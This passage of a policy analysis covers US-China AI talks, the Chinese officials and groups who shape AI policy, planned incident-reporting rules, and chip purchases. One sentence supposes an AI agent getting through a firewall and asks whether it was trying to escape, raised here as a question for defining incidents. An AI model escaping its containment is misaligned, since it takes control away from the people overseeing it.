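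Convenience is a simpler explanation for the change than a victory for the planners. Xi and Trump had agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He and Bessent already had a working channel, so the governments didn't need to create another. He's role shows that he is trusted to negotiate with Washington, but it may have nothing to do with his views on large models.

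The agenda for the next round of talks isn't especially economic either. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* summarises a 2 October post by a social media account run by the state broadcaster, which quoted Chinese negotiators on their plans. The negotiators wanted to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They also wanted rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and with what information.

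He can't settle these questions without technical help. If an agent gets through one firewall and then stops, somebody has to judge whether it strayed by accident or was trying to escape. Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutions. That could let members of the China AI Safety and Development Association influence how officials define danger, which may matter more in practice than a forecast of general AI.

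AI remained on the leaders' agenda through late November. In October, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss rules that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release. Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that they should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The governments set the next round for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網.

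### Access, requests and results

| Group | Access to top leaders | Main requests | Visible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company founders | Occasional meetings, usually with many other guests | Chips, paying customers, more risk-taking | A law protecting private business, passed in April 2025 |
| Economic planners | Daily work inside the government | AI in factories, less duplication | National targets, rising adoption, the lead in talks with Washington |
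| Scientists at state-backed institutes | Lectures, proposals, committees | Basic research, national programmes, safety rules | Funding for institutes, a test standard in Beijing |

The planners have by far the best access. He Lifeng has sat on the Politburo since 2022, so he was a member when Zheng lectured it in 2025. This makes it awkward to call him a "rival" to the scientists, because he is one of the people they are trying to inform. Both founders and scientists could have contributed to his expectations.

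The founders' result in the table is weaker than it looks. The law on private business passed ten weeks after Xi met them, but the legislature already had a draft in December 2024. As with Zhu's laboratory, much of the support was already under way before the meeting.

Chips may provide better evidence, as a case where the groups wanted different things. Lin and Yao both described computing power as a serious constraint, and Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200 under licence. Bessent said in November that they had ordered quite few because China was trying to build its own chip technology, though he thought it might still be several years behind. If he is right, the planners' long-standing goal of self-reliance has taken priority over the laboratories' immediate needs.

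An official who expected general AI within two or three years would find that choice hard to defend, since the better chips are available now. The choice may therefore mean that the people making it expect a long contest. But they could also believe general AI is close and still refuse to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off at any time. Bessent also has an interest in reporting low orders, because they help him argue that selling the H200 does America little harm.
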